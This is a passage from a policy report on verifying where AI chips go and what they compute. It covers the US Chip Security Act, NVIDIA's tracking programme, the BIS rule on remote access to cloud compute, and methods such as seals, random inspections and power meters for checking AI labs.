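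The amendment applies to chips designed or marketed for data centres when someone exports them, re-exports them or transfers them within a foreign country. It doesn't apply to chips in the United States. It places duties on companies that design chips, such as NVIDIA, but not on those that only manufacture them.

These chips would need a "chip security mechanism" that lets the government check whether someone has illegally diverted them to a destination of concern. The mechanism doesn't have to be part of the chip. Destinations of concern include every country under a US arms embargo, such as China, and any others that the Secretary of Commerce adds.

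| Permitted method | Who supplies the evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular on-site audits or inventories | Inspectors | An owner with enough warning can bring chips back for the visit |
| Regular statements that all chips are accounted for | A US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another approved body | The company is reporting on its own chips |
| Location checks using a trusted landmark server | The chip and whoever runs the server | Stolen keys, slow networks and disconnected chips |
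| Another method that the Secretary considers reliable | Depends on the method | Depends on the method |

The "attestations" that the amendment describes, shown in the second row, are a company's statements about its chips, not signed reports from the chips themselves. The company would have to certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. This would suit an American cloud company with data centres abroad.

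The Secretary could choose different methods for different regions and companies. A buyer in a country with little smuggling might need only an annual inventory, while one in a known transit country might also need location checks.

Earlier versions were stricter. An August 2025 text from the House Rules Committee (2025) required a mechanism that permits location verification and required licence holders to notify the government of certain problems. Under Huizenga's amendment, the final rule "may include" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. Companies would first have a reasonable time to recheck or repair the mechanism. Without this duty, a scheme could detect a missing chip without the government finding out.

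The amendment would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip, with its location and current user. The department could demand this information from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or distributing the chip. The record may matter more than any particular tracking technology, because an inspector needs a list of chips to notice that one is missing.

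The amendment does not direct the Secretary to require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing stops a chip from working outside a permitted area), but it does not ban such mechanisms either. The same part of the amendment preserves the department's other powers under export law, and a company could still add an off-switch voluntarily. The distinction matters to foreign buyers, since Fortune (2025) reported that Chinese officials had questioned the safety of NVIDIA's chips after American discussions of kill switches, although NVIDIA denies building any.

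Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor of the Act, said in May 2025 that he was planning a bill that would also stop chips from starting up without a proper export licence. The bill would add a licence check like those described earlier, giving whoever issued the licences power over working data centres abroad.

The requirements would arrive slowly. If the Act became law at the end of 2026, Huizenga's deadlines would fall as follows.

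| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on suitable mechanisms | 210 days after enactment | Late July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days after enactment | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule and first requirements | One year after enactment | End of 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years after enactment | End of 2028 |
| Requirements based on that assessment, if any | Two years after the assessment | End of 2030 |

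The Secretary could also waive the requirements after finding that they unduly burden American competitiveness, are inconsistent with national security, and leave problems from foreign chips that other export powers haven't solved. Congress would receive 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

As of early December 2026, the Act had a good chance of becoming law. The Senate's defence bill already contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* explains that the version the House had passed contained no comparable provisions. Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reported that House and Senate leaders then approved adding the Act to the final bill. Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval they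 needed, agreed on 3 December. Eastland's sources described the changes as minimal, but as of 4 December the negotiators had not released the final text. Both chambers still had to pass the bill and the president had to sign it, but Congress has passed this bill every year for more than half a century.

### Who would hold the five powers?

NVIDIA's programme and the Act would divide authority between a company and a government department.

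| Power | Under Fleet Intelligence | Under Huizenga's version of the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring | The GPU measures its firmware, and the customer's agent collects other data | Auditors may count chips, or a landmark server may time their replies |
| Signing | Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs sign their reports, with keys that NVIDIA certifies | The same, if Commerce accepts signed reports; otherwise an auditor or company signs a statement |
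| Defining acceptable state | NVIDIA, for drivers and firmware | Commerce, for destinations and acceptable methods |
| Revoking | NVIDIA, for certificates and software versions | Commerce, for export licences; NVIDIA keeps its control of certificates |
| Enforcing | NVIDIA, by refusing chips or support | Commerce, through penalties under export law |

Commerce would have the legal authority but not necessarily its own evidence. If it relied on NVIDIA's software, it would be judging NVIDIA's customers from data that NVIDIA had collected and checked. On-site audits would give it independent evidence. Running its own landmark servers would also help, though it would still need NVIDIA's certificates to know that a reply came from a genuine chip.

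NVIDIA may have some power over smuggled chips even without tracking. The Next Web's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end* (2026) reports Huang's claim that advanced data centres can't function without trusted software and continuing support. This could make smuggled systems less useful over time. Buyers still pay billions of dollars for them, though, so it isn't a complete deterrent.

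### The chip maker's conflict of interest

NVIDIA sells the chip, certifies its key, publishes the reference values and runs the verifier. In principle, it could certify a false key and accept a report signed with it. But that would be deliberate fraud, and the engineers who carried it out could testify about it.

A more likely failure is that NVIDIA doesn't investigate thoroughly. Suppose 200 GPUs at a foreign neocloud stop reporting. The cause might be a network fault, a routine repair or smuggling to China. Without a legal reporting duty, NVIDIA could decide how long to wait, whether to send an inspector and when to tell BIS, and it could make each of these decisions badly without forging anything.

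NVIDIA's customer may also be its business partner. For some neoclouds, NVIDIA guarantees part of a data centre's revenue so that the neocloud can borrow to build it. In return, NVIDIA takes a share of the rental revenue above the guaranteed amount. NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that under this arrangement "we get paid twice", first for the hardware and then from the rent. By November 2026 the company's commitments to neoclouds stood at $32 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. If NVIDIA cut off one of these partners, it might lose its share of the rent and have to pay on the guarantee.

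NVIDIA also has strong reasons to prevent smuggling. Lawful sales of less advanced chips to China brought in $2.4 billion of its $115.8 billion quarterly revenue, or about 2 per cent. A government that concluded NVIDIA was helping smugglers could do much more damage to the rest of its business. However, the 2 per cent doesn't show how much NVIDIA gains from smuggling, because its accounts record smuggled chips as sales to other places. Fear of punishment also gives NVIDIA a reason to avoid being caught, but not necessarily to find and report its own customers' violations.

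Bloomberg recently found NVIDIA Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre, and the server maker Gigabyte confirmed that it had originally shipped the servers to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. NVIDIA announced compulsory Fleet Intelligence later, so the case didn't test that system. But the case gives BIS a reason to want evidence that doesn't pass through the seller.

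NVIDIA has responded with a board committee on export controls and a new chief compliance officer, who will report to both the chief executive and the board. This may help staff raise concerns, but everyone involved would still answer to the company.

Rewards for informants could produce more independent evidence. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected in cases they helped to prove. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that BIS would also have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. An informant would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine, enough to tempt someone in a smuggling network or at a chip company.

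The worry about NVIDIA's many roles is therefore justified, mainly because the company can choose what to investigate and report. Requiring it to report failed checks would remove some of that discretion and add little burden. Unfortunately, Huizenga's text makes this requirement optional.

### Objections to tracking, and the replies

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that requiring location-verification features in American chips would create new vulnerabilities, which could compromise systems that use the chips, including those of allies. Under Huizenga's amendment, the Commerce Department could accept on-site audits, which leave the chip unchanged. The amendment doesn't direct the Secretary to require any mechanism that meaningfully undermines cybersecurity, or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware. The later assessments of stronger mechanisms would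 have to consider whether those mechanisms introduce new vulnerabilities.

Some risks would remain outside the chip. NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence agent is read-only, but an attacker who took over its updates might install malicious software on thousands of servers. A central record of where every exported chip is and who uses it would also be useful to spies. Neither risk seems large enough to rule out tracking, but both are reasons to collect no more data than BIS needs.

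The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has also questioned whether tracking would work, calling the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, quotes this as a reason to leave the Act out of the defence bill. But according to a summary by Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported that NVIDIA had privately told Foster the requirements were technically doable. NVIDIA then announced its own compulsory tracking programme.

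This is good evidence that NVIDIA can track chips whose owners cooperate, but much weaker evidence that the method would work against a smuggler, where "untested" still seems fair. NVIDIA's current signed reports may also be too slow for a delay-based check. If producing one took 100 ms, the check could only place the chip within 10,000 km, which would rule out very little. NVIDIA might need to add a faster signed reply to the firmware, and an independent team should then try to defeat it.

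The Townhall author worries mainly about lost sales. He recalls that in 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and foreign manufacturers began to advertise satellites without American parts. He fears the same will happen with AI chips, and notes that the Chinese company Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

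Huawei's growth is better evidence about limits on selling chips to China than about tracking them elsewhere, since the Chip Security Act wasn't in force at the time. A lawful buyer in Malaysia could still buy as many chips as its licence allowed. It might dislike having to report to Washington, but better tracking could also make Washington more willing to approve the sale. Supporters make this argument, and some companies endorsed the Act in a June 2026 letter that disputed the claim about lost sales. Huizenga's amendment would also have the Secretary recommend where chips with these mechanisms could qualify for looser export controls.

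The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation for Congress, examined the committee's version in May. CBO's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) put the government's cost at $12 million from 2026 to 2031, mostly for the equivalent of ten full-time employees at BIS. CBO expected one private cost, supplying information to the department, to stay below $214 million a year. That figure is a legal threshold, and it excludes the cost of meeting the conditions of an export licence, including any tracking mechanism. The full cost to chip companies and their customers could therefore be much higher.

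Ten employees may also be too few. If the scheme covered a million accelerators and each month failed to confirm the location of one in 1,000 for innocent reasons, BIS would receive 1,000 false alarms a month. That is 100 for each new employee, who would also have to write regulations and process licences. BIS would need the chip companies to sort most of the alarms first, which would give NVIDIA back some of the discretion that a reporting duty was meant to remove.

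Other critics think the Act is too weak. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who says she has no legal expertise, objects that the text calls for "periodic" audits without requiring them to be random or at short notice. An owner who knew the date could move incriminating equipment off the site beforehand or, as the table above suggests, bring missing chips back for the count. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations by requiring surprise visits. Rehman also considers the deadlines far too long. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (July 2025) had already extended the main one from 180 days to a year. But the deadlines are upper limits, as she points out, so the department could act sooner, starting with audits, which need no new technology.

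## What changes when the operator is a cloud customer?

A company that rents GPUs from a cloud provider decides what runs on them but has no physical access to them. The provider houses the machines but may not know what its customer is computing. A regulator, possibly in another country, may see neither the machines nor the work, so it has to learn about both from the provider and the customer.

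| Party | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Choose the software and data inside its virtual machines, resell capacity, rent from several providers | Open the server, or hide a rented GPU from the provider |
| Provider | Identify the customer, count its chips and hours, cut it off, open the server | Read what a sound TEE protects, or see what the customer does elsewhere |
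| Regulator | Demand records, set rules, punish firms within its reach | See the hardware or the workload without help from someone who has access |

A cloud customer doesn't have the physical access that let researchers extract signing keys from older AMD processors. To fake a report about its own workload, it would have to find a flaw in the software or bribe somebody at the provider. Today's TEEs are therefore most reliable when the customer is the suspect and the provider is honest. Incomplete measurement is still a danger, because the customer chooses the software and can look for inputs that the hash doesn't cover.

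The provider also already has a full list of its GPUs, which is needed to spot a hidden virtual machine. It can stop renting out any GPU that no approved machine reports. An inspector at a lab's own data centre would have to establish that list first.

### A technology built to keep the provider out

TEEs protect a cloud customer from its provider, but a regulator may want the provider to monitor the customer. If the TEE works as intended, the provider can't do this by looking inside it.

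Regulators could forbid large customers to use TEEs, but that would expose medical records and secret models to the provider's staff and to anyone who broke into its systems. Much of what a regulator needs is visible from the outside anyway. The provider knows who signed the contract and who pays, and its invoices put a ceiling on how much computing the customer did. At $10^{15}$ operations a second, reaching the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations takes at least

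$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{15} \times 3{,}600} \approx 2.8\ \text{million GPU-hours}.$$

At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that costs about $8.3 million. An H100 can run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so a cautious provider would halve the figure. Any customer that has spent less than about $4 million can't have reached the threshold on that provider's machines, whatever it was running.

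The provider can also see how it has connected the servers, how much data passes between them and how much power they draw. A large training run usually needs many GPUs on fast links, exchanging data in regular bursts. A chatbot service more often uses smaller groups of GPUs that answer requests from outside. But a customer could disguise one as the other with dummy traffic, and some training methods have the model generate large amounts of text, which looks like ordinary use. A provider can use these signals to decide which customers to question, but they don't reliably show what a customer did.

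Only attestation can identify the software inside the protected machine while the contents stay hidden from the provider. It can also identify the model if the system measures it. The customer could send the attestation evidence to the provider or directly to the regulator.

### From a proposal to a rule

In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues argued for using cloud providers as regulatory intermediaries. Under their proposal, providers would secure the AI systems they host, keep records, verify customers' activities and act against those who break the rules. They argued that providers could tell how much compute a job used, and whether it was training a model or running one, from information they largely already have.

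American export law had mostly not restricted rented compute. BIS concluded in January 2009, and repeated in 2014, that its rules didn't cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could apparently still rent them abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this gap to the rise of Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand among the leading importers of AI chips.

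The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026 and is meant to close the gap. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide a large amount of compute to restricted companies, those whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

The rule measures compute in total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. The threshold is 12 million TPP, summed over all the chips that restricted companies can access. An H100 has a TPP of about 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch.

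The company exporting or reselling the chips needs a licence before delivery if it knows that the data centre will provide restricted companies with more than this amount. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must also find out how the data centre screens its customers, including how it identifies their owners. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knew of the forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt before going ahead.

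After delivery, the duty to get authorisation passes to whoever has the chips. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), if a data centre later starts providing restricted access, its owner, its operator or another party making the transfer must get authorisation. This applies even to a company that took no part in the original export. A supplier that ships without a licence must tell the recipient about this duty, so that the recipient can't claim not to have known.

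The supplier is therefore liable for an unlicensed shipment it knew would serve a forbidden use, and the data centre is liable for an unlicensed change of use. A foreign data centre may be beyond the reach of American courts, but it probably wants more American chips. Data centres that already serve restricted companies on a significant scale must have a licence, not just a pending application, by 17 February 2027 to continue doing so, or they will "face future export restrictions". BIS also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements against countries that tolerate evasion.

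The rule's legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate such services. BIS now maintains that its rules have prohibited some of these rentals since 2023. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past arrangements "significant but contestable". Agencies may also have disagreed over whether to issue the rule. WilmerHale sees a sign of this in BIS's announcement that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed it.

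### A server that never moves

Suppose a cloud provider has 2,000 H100s in a data centre in Norway. A Norwegian engineering company rents 800 of them until the end of March 2027. In April, without moving any servers or changing their firmware, the provider rents the same 800 to a company in Singapore whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shanghai.

| Check | March | April |
|---|---|---|
| Reply time to a landmark server in Oslo | 2 ms, pass | 2 ms, pass |
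| GPU's certificate, driver and firmware | Pass | Pass |
| Headquarters of the customer's ultimate parent | Norway | China |
| Compute for restricted companies | None | 12.8 million TPP |
| Licence needed under the new rule | No | Yes |

The chip's evidence is accurate in both months, because the chip's location and firmware don't depend on who rents it. The provider would learn about the change only by checking who owns the new customer. It would then have to get a licence before giving the customer access, even though it exported nothing in April.

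If the Singapore company in the example rented only 700 GPUs, the total would be 11.2 million TPP and the new threshold wouldn't apply. If two unrelated Chinese companies each rented 400, they would have 6.4 million TPP apiece and 12.8 million combined. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer finds that the rule doesn't make clear whether the provider has to add the two totals.

A smaller data centre might need a licence even if its total is below the threshold. If it had 500 H100s and rented them all to a Shanghai company, the total would be 8 million TPP. But according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS says an older control already applies when a restricted company is the exclusive or primary remote user, which means more than 50 per cent.

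The hardest case for the provider is a reseller. Suppose a German company with German owners rents the 800 GPUs and uses them to train a model for a client in Shanghai. An ordinary identity check on the German company would find nothing wrong. The rule still applies if the provider knows about the client, and it also covers customers that provide models to a restricted company. Katten advises data centres to ask customers what they will use the compute for. It also recommends contracts that forbid resale to restricted companies and let the data centre audit or suspend a customer, though a dishonest reseller could still sign one.

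None of these duties involves a signed report from a chip, but such a report could help with one exemption. The rule doesn't require a licence for compute that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop. Systems that generate text, images or software don't qualify. To use the exemption, the supplier gives BIS the customer's name, the amount of compute and an account of its checks. A customer could pass those checks and then load a language model on the same GPUs. If every rented GPU had to send signed reports from a virtual machine that could load only an approved recommender, the provider would have technical evidence that the customer was complying with the exemption, without seeing the customer's data.

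Somebody would have to approve each recommender and its updates, which may be more trouble than applying for a licence. Companies also need to know whether the exemption lasts. Katten notes that the rule's introduction contradicts the rule itself by stating that data centres serving recommender systems can continue for 90 days but then need a licence.

### Splitting the work across providers

A customer can stay under the threshold at every provider and still have far more compute in total, even if each provider's records are complete and accurate. For example, a customer that rents 700 H100s from each of four providers gets 11.2 million TPP from each, but has 2,800 GPUs and 44.8 million TPP in total.

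The rule adds up compute across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This clearly covers one provider with several connected sites. It might also cover four separate providers if the customer's own software connected them, but the four might not know about each other, and the licence requirement depends on knowledge.

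Splitting a single training run across sites can slow it down, because the sites have to keep their copies of the model synchronized. Suppose the model has 100 billion weights of two bytes each. One full exchange is then 200 gigabytes, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the sites exchanged weights after every ten-second training step, the GPUs would spend about 94 per cent of their time waiting. If they exchanged weights every 500 steps, that would fall to about 3 per cent. Exchanging less often can make the training less effective, but researchers have developed methods that reduce this effect. A customer could also avoid the problem by giving each provider a separate job, such as preparing data, training or testing.

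Even one provider can supply a lot of compute. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, 750 H100s would perform about $9.5 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a year, almost the EU's threshold. In about 39 days, they would pass the $10^{24}$ limit in the treaty proposal discussed earlier. The American rule limits how much compute a restricted company can use at once, so it can't replace a limit on the total compute that goes into a model.

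To catch splitting, somebody would have to combine the providers' records. Each provider could report its large customers to the regulator, with each customer's ultimate parent and GPU-hours, and the regulator could add up the hours for each parent. The reporting threshold would have to be well below the licensing threshold, or the four providers in the example would have nothing to report. The monthly reports that the new rule requires don't serve this purpose, because they cover chip shipments to American-owned companies in five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion.

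A company could prevent its computing use from being added up across providers by using a different front company at each one. Signed receipts that stayed with the model, like those proposed for FlexHEG, would be harder to evade because they would record the work done at each site regardless of who paid. But every provider the customer used would need hardware that issued and checked the receipts.

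### Testing a model that neither side can see

The pilot on Google's cloud described earlier (*Double Blind Evals*, by Trask and colleagues) kept the evaluators' questions from Google, which might otherwise have trained on them, deliberately or by accident. It was also meant to hide Google's model from the evaluators. The procedure for an AI company and an evaluator has five steps.

1. One side rents the machine and starts it. Its only special privilege is that it can turn the machine off.
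2. Each side requests a signed hash of the software and checks it before sending anything.
3. The company sends its model and the code that runs it, and the evaluator sends its questions and the code that scores the answers. Either side may black out secret passages of code.
4. A program checks that the hidden passages call only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data over a network.
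5. Both sides approve the code. The machine runs it and releases the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

In 2024 Trask and colleagues tried an earlier version with the UK's AI Safety Institute and the AI company Anthropic, using GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of test data. The new pilot tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on one NVIDIA H100 attached to an Intel processor. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used questions that no model had processed before, on subjects such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate set of private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore.

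The paper shows that the procedure works for one fairly small commercial model, but it publishes no test scores or speed measurements. Its estimate that computing speed falls by less than 5 per cent comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article. It reports that the main obstacle was the human work of agreeing contracts and reviewing code. Larger models need many GPUs on encrypted connections, which the team has not yet tried.

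The pilot also fell short of its own design in ways that left the evaluators more dependent on Google. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Gemini's code used proprietary components that the evaluators couldn't inspect and the program couldn't check against the list. Outsiders can read the source code of the operating system Google supplied, but they can't rebuild an identical copy, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report. This made Google the verifier as well as the model's owner and custodian, so the evaluators had to trust it as well as the chip makers. Google took less risk, since its model never left its own cloud, but it also relied on the chip makers and on the software that kept the evaluators' code from copying the model.

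A regulator could adapt the procedure for cloud customers. The customer would bring its model and the regulator would bring a test, such as one that checks whether a model described as a recommender system can write software. The cloud provider would supply the machine and learn only whether the model had passed. For the result to be convincing, the verifier should be independent of both the customer and the provider. The regulator would also have to compare the tested model's hash with the hash in the reports from the customer's other GPUs, to confirm that they were running the same model.

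### When the provider is part of the problem

A provider may not want to know who its customer is. At $3 an hour, the 800 GPUs in the Norwegian example bring in about $21 million a year, and the provider could lose that contract if it looked closely at who owns the customer. It could also help a customer cheat without forging a chip's signature, by dividing one account among three front companies or accepting an implausible claim that the GPUs are used for recommender systems.

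If the provider were willing to go further, it could let the customer attack the hardware directly, or leave some GPUs off the list. Attestation is strong against a cloud customer because the provider controls access to the machine, so collusion would remove much of that strength. The chip maker's keys and certificates would still be an obstacle, but an operator with physical access has more ways around them.

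The rule's presumption of knowledge gives even a reluctant provider a reason to keep proper records, since suppliers may refuse to sell it more chips without them. But a supplier that wants the sale may not examine those records closely, so a regulator also needs evidence from people who don't profit from renting out the chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. Customs officers and the electricity company could check those figures, which would help expose undeclared chips. Bank records showing who paid the rent would be better evidence of who was using the chips.

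Some large cloud providers also develop AI, which creates a different conflict of interest. A provider that has to verify its customers' work could learn when a rival among them started a large training run and how many GPUs it used. The provider already knows some of this from its invoices, but a duty to investigate would give it an excuse to ask for more. The customer could instead send its detailed evidence to the regulator or an independent verifier, which would tell the provider only whether to continue the service.

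When a cloud provider trains its own model, there is no outside customer to identify. The company keeps the records of its own GPU-hours, and it employs both the people who decide what to run and the people who can open the servers.

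## What changes when an AI lab holds the machines itself?

An AI lab with its own data centre is both operator and custodian. It decides what to run, and its staff can open any server at any time and keep it open for as long as they need. The lab also controls the building, power supply, network, security cameras and repair records.

A lab that holds its own machines has no independent provider between it and the regulator. Ansari notes that cloud billing records don't cover machines an organisation runs on its own premises.

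Some outsiders still see part of what happens. The chip maker knows how many chips it delivered, the electricity company knows how much power the site drew, and if the lab leases its building, the landlord may control the entrance. None of them can tell whether someone has altered a server.

Attestation still catches honest mistakes, such as an outdated driver, and cheating by employees who have access only to the software. It is much weaker against a lab whose managers are willing to tamper with the hardware.

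### What the chip makers exclude

TEEs protect a customer's data from the machine's owner, but when a lab runs its own models on its own machines, the data already belongs to the lab. The regulator instead needs the chip's signing key to stay secret from the lab.

In the white paper that introduced its current protection for virtual machines, AMD (2020) says the protection can block an attacker who removes memory chips and examines them offline. It doesn't cover attacks on the memory connection while the virtual machine is running. AMD says these attacks "require a significant level of local access and resources", both of which an AI lab has when it holds the machines itself.

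That passage is about attacks that change the contents of memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) extends the exclusion to an attack on the secrecy of memory, for which AMD plans no mitigations. AMD sometimes fixes flaws outside its guarantee, but a regulator can't rely on fixes that AMD never promised. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes one such flaw, which requires physical access to exploit and for which AMD released fixes in December 2025.

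Intel (2026) lists its guarantees for two modes of memory protection. Against software attacks, both modes keep memory secret, prevent tampering and stop an attacker from restoring an old copy of its contents. Against physical attacks, both keep memory only partially secret, and neither stops an attacker from restoring old contents. Only the stronger mode protects against tampering in a physical attack, and that protection is partial. Intel adds that its encryption works best when a physical attacker sees the encrypted memory only once. A lab that holds the machine can return to it every day.

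*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) lists "basic physical attacks" as covered and "sophisticated physical attacks" as excluded, without defining the boundary between them. The GPU's protected mode also needs a compatible Intel or AMD processor and relies on it to protect the server's main memory, so the processor makers' exclusions limit what NVIDIA can offer. Ansari quotes a RAND report's finding that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

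Intel acknowledges that researchers with physical access to a machine have broken processor attestation. The company doesn't plan to list these attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws, because it never claimed to prevent them. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats this position after researchers extended their work to newer processors. The regulator therefore has no repaired version to demand or faulty version to revoke.

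A valid report from a lab's own machine is therefore weaker evidence than the same report from a rented one. To see how much weaker, suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a company is cheating, and that an honest company always passes. If a cheat could obtain a valid false report 2 per cent of the time on a rented machine, a pass would lower the regulator's suspicion to

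$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.02}{0.10 \times 0.02 + 0.90} \approx 0.2\ \text{per cent}.$$

If a cheat could pass the check 60 per cent of the time on its own machine, the same pass would lower the estimated probability of cheating only to about 6 per cent. The 2 and 60 per cent figures are invented, but they illustrate how physical access raises a cheat's chance of passing.

Intel advises anyone who relies on a report to find out how well the machine is physically protected. It suggests that owners use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control. This helps a cloud customer, who learns that the machine is in a large provider's guarded building. But a regulator checking a lab learns only that the lab itself controls the machine producing the evidence.

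### Evidence from outside the chip

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) looked for ways to check AI work without relying on the chip's own report. They wrote about agreements between states, but most of the devices they described would also work at a company. A sensible division of the work at a lab would be as follows.

| Measure | Who installs it | Who holds the keys or secrets | What it catches |
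|---|---|---|---|
| Seals and enclosures | The inspector, after checking the server | The inspector holds the seal records and the list of enclosure keys | Somebody opening a server |
| Inspections | The inspector brings the equipment | The inspector holds the inventory and the list of machines to check | Altered, missing or extra machines |
| Power meters and network taps | The inspector, using devices that both sides have examined | The inspector holds the list of device keys; both sides control access to sensitive recordings | Activity that doesn't fit the declared work |
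| Random challenges | The lab installs software that the inspector has approved | The inspector generates the random numbers | A model or job other than the declared one |
| Recomputation | Both sides set up the trusted machine | Each side holds half of what unlocks it | False records of declared work |

The lab still controls the building, so it could attack a meter as well as a server. But a site with 10,000 accelerators might need only a few dozen meters, which an inspector can protect and revisit much more easily than the accelerators.

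### Seals and repairs

A seal shows whether somebody has opened a server since the inspector last checked it. One simple kind is varnish containing glitter, which dries in a pattern that is very hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern and compares it with the photograph on the next visit. If the lab could access the photographs, it could open the server, reseal it and replace the old photograph with one of the new pattern.

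An electronic enclosure can be checked remotely because it holds a secret key that it erases when opened. A correctly signed reply to a nonce therefore suggests that the enclosure is still closed. According to Baker and colleagues, engineers still have to design and manufacture suitable enclosures for servers. Neither kind of seal reveals an alteration made before the inspector applied it.

Technicians also open servers for legitimate reasons. If 5 per cent of 10,000 machines needed a repair each year, technicians would break about ten seals a week. The lab could hide tampering among these repairs by reporting a fault in each machine it wanted to alter. An inspector should therefore attend repairs where possible, and check repaired machines more often than the rest.

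### How many machines to inspect

Suppose a lab has altered 100 of its 10,000 machines so that they can sign false reports. Each accelerator counts as one machine, and inspectors examine 300 of them, chosen at random. Each choice has a 99 per cent chance of landing on a sound machine, so the chance that they miss all 100 altered ones is about

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05.$$

They have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered machine, but only if they can recognise one when they see it and the inventory lists every machine on the site. If the lab keeps its altered machines in a room that isn't on the inventory, the chance is zero.

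The probability also falls if the alterations are hard to recognise or the lab alters fewer machines. According to the earlier calculation for undeclared chips, about 32 accelerators running at full speed can reach the treaty proposal's threshold in a year.

| Altered machines | Chance of recognising one when examined | Machines inspected | Probability of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 300 | 95% |
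| 100 | 50% | 300 | 78% |
| 100 | 10% | 300 | 26% |
| 32 | 100% | 300 | 62% |
| 32 | 100% | 890 | 95% |

How the inspectors choose accelerators also affects their chance of finding an altered one. Accelerators usually come in servers of eight, and it would be quicker to open 37 whole servers than to pick 300 accelerators scattered across the building. But if the lab had put all its altered accelerators in 13 servers, the quicker method would find any of them only about a third of the time.

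The lab shouldn't know in advance which machines the inspectors will examine. Examining 300 machines could take a week or more, and if the inspectors announced the full list at the start, the lab's staff could replace an altered machine before its inspection. The inspectors can prevent this by announcing the machines in small batches and starting on each batch immediately.

Recognising an altered machine is the hardest part. Inspectors can compare a server with a known good one using photographs, X-rays and electrical tests, but the most thorough examination of a chip destroys it. Ansari describes an AI audit framework, proposed by Brundage and colleagues, whose highest level includes short-notice visits and destructive tests on samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues consider that level not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Ordinary visits need no new technology, but they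 take a lot of labour and don't provide continuous monitoring.

### Power meters and network taps

Meters can run between visits. A site with 10,000 accelerators draws about 20 megawatts, at the 2 kilowatts per accelerator assumed earlier. According to Ansari, training BLOOM, a large public language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That averages 150 kilowatts, less than 1 per cent of the site's power.

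An inspector would need an accurate meter and an equally accurate prediction of the declared work's power use to notice an extra job of that size. Baker and colleagues list this prediction among the unsolved research problems. Until it is solved, a power meter is better at revealing a large undeclared hall than a small undeclared job. The meter should be on the cable entering the site, and any on-site generators would need their own meters.

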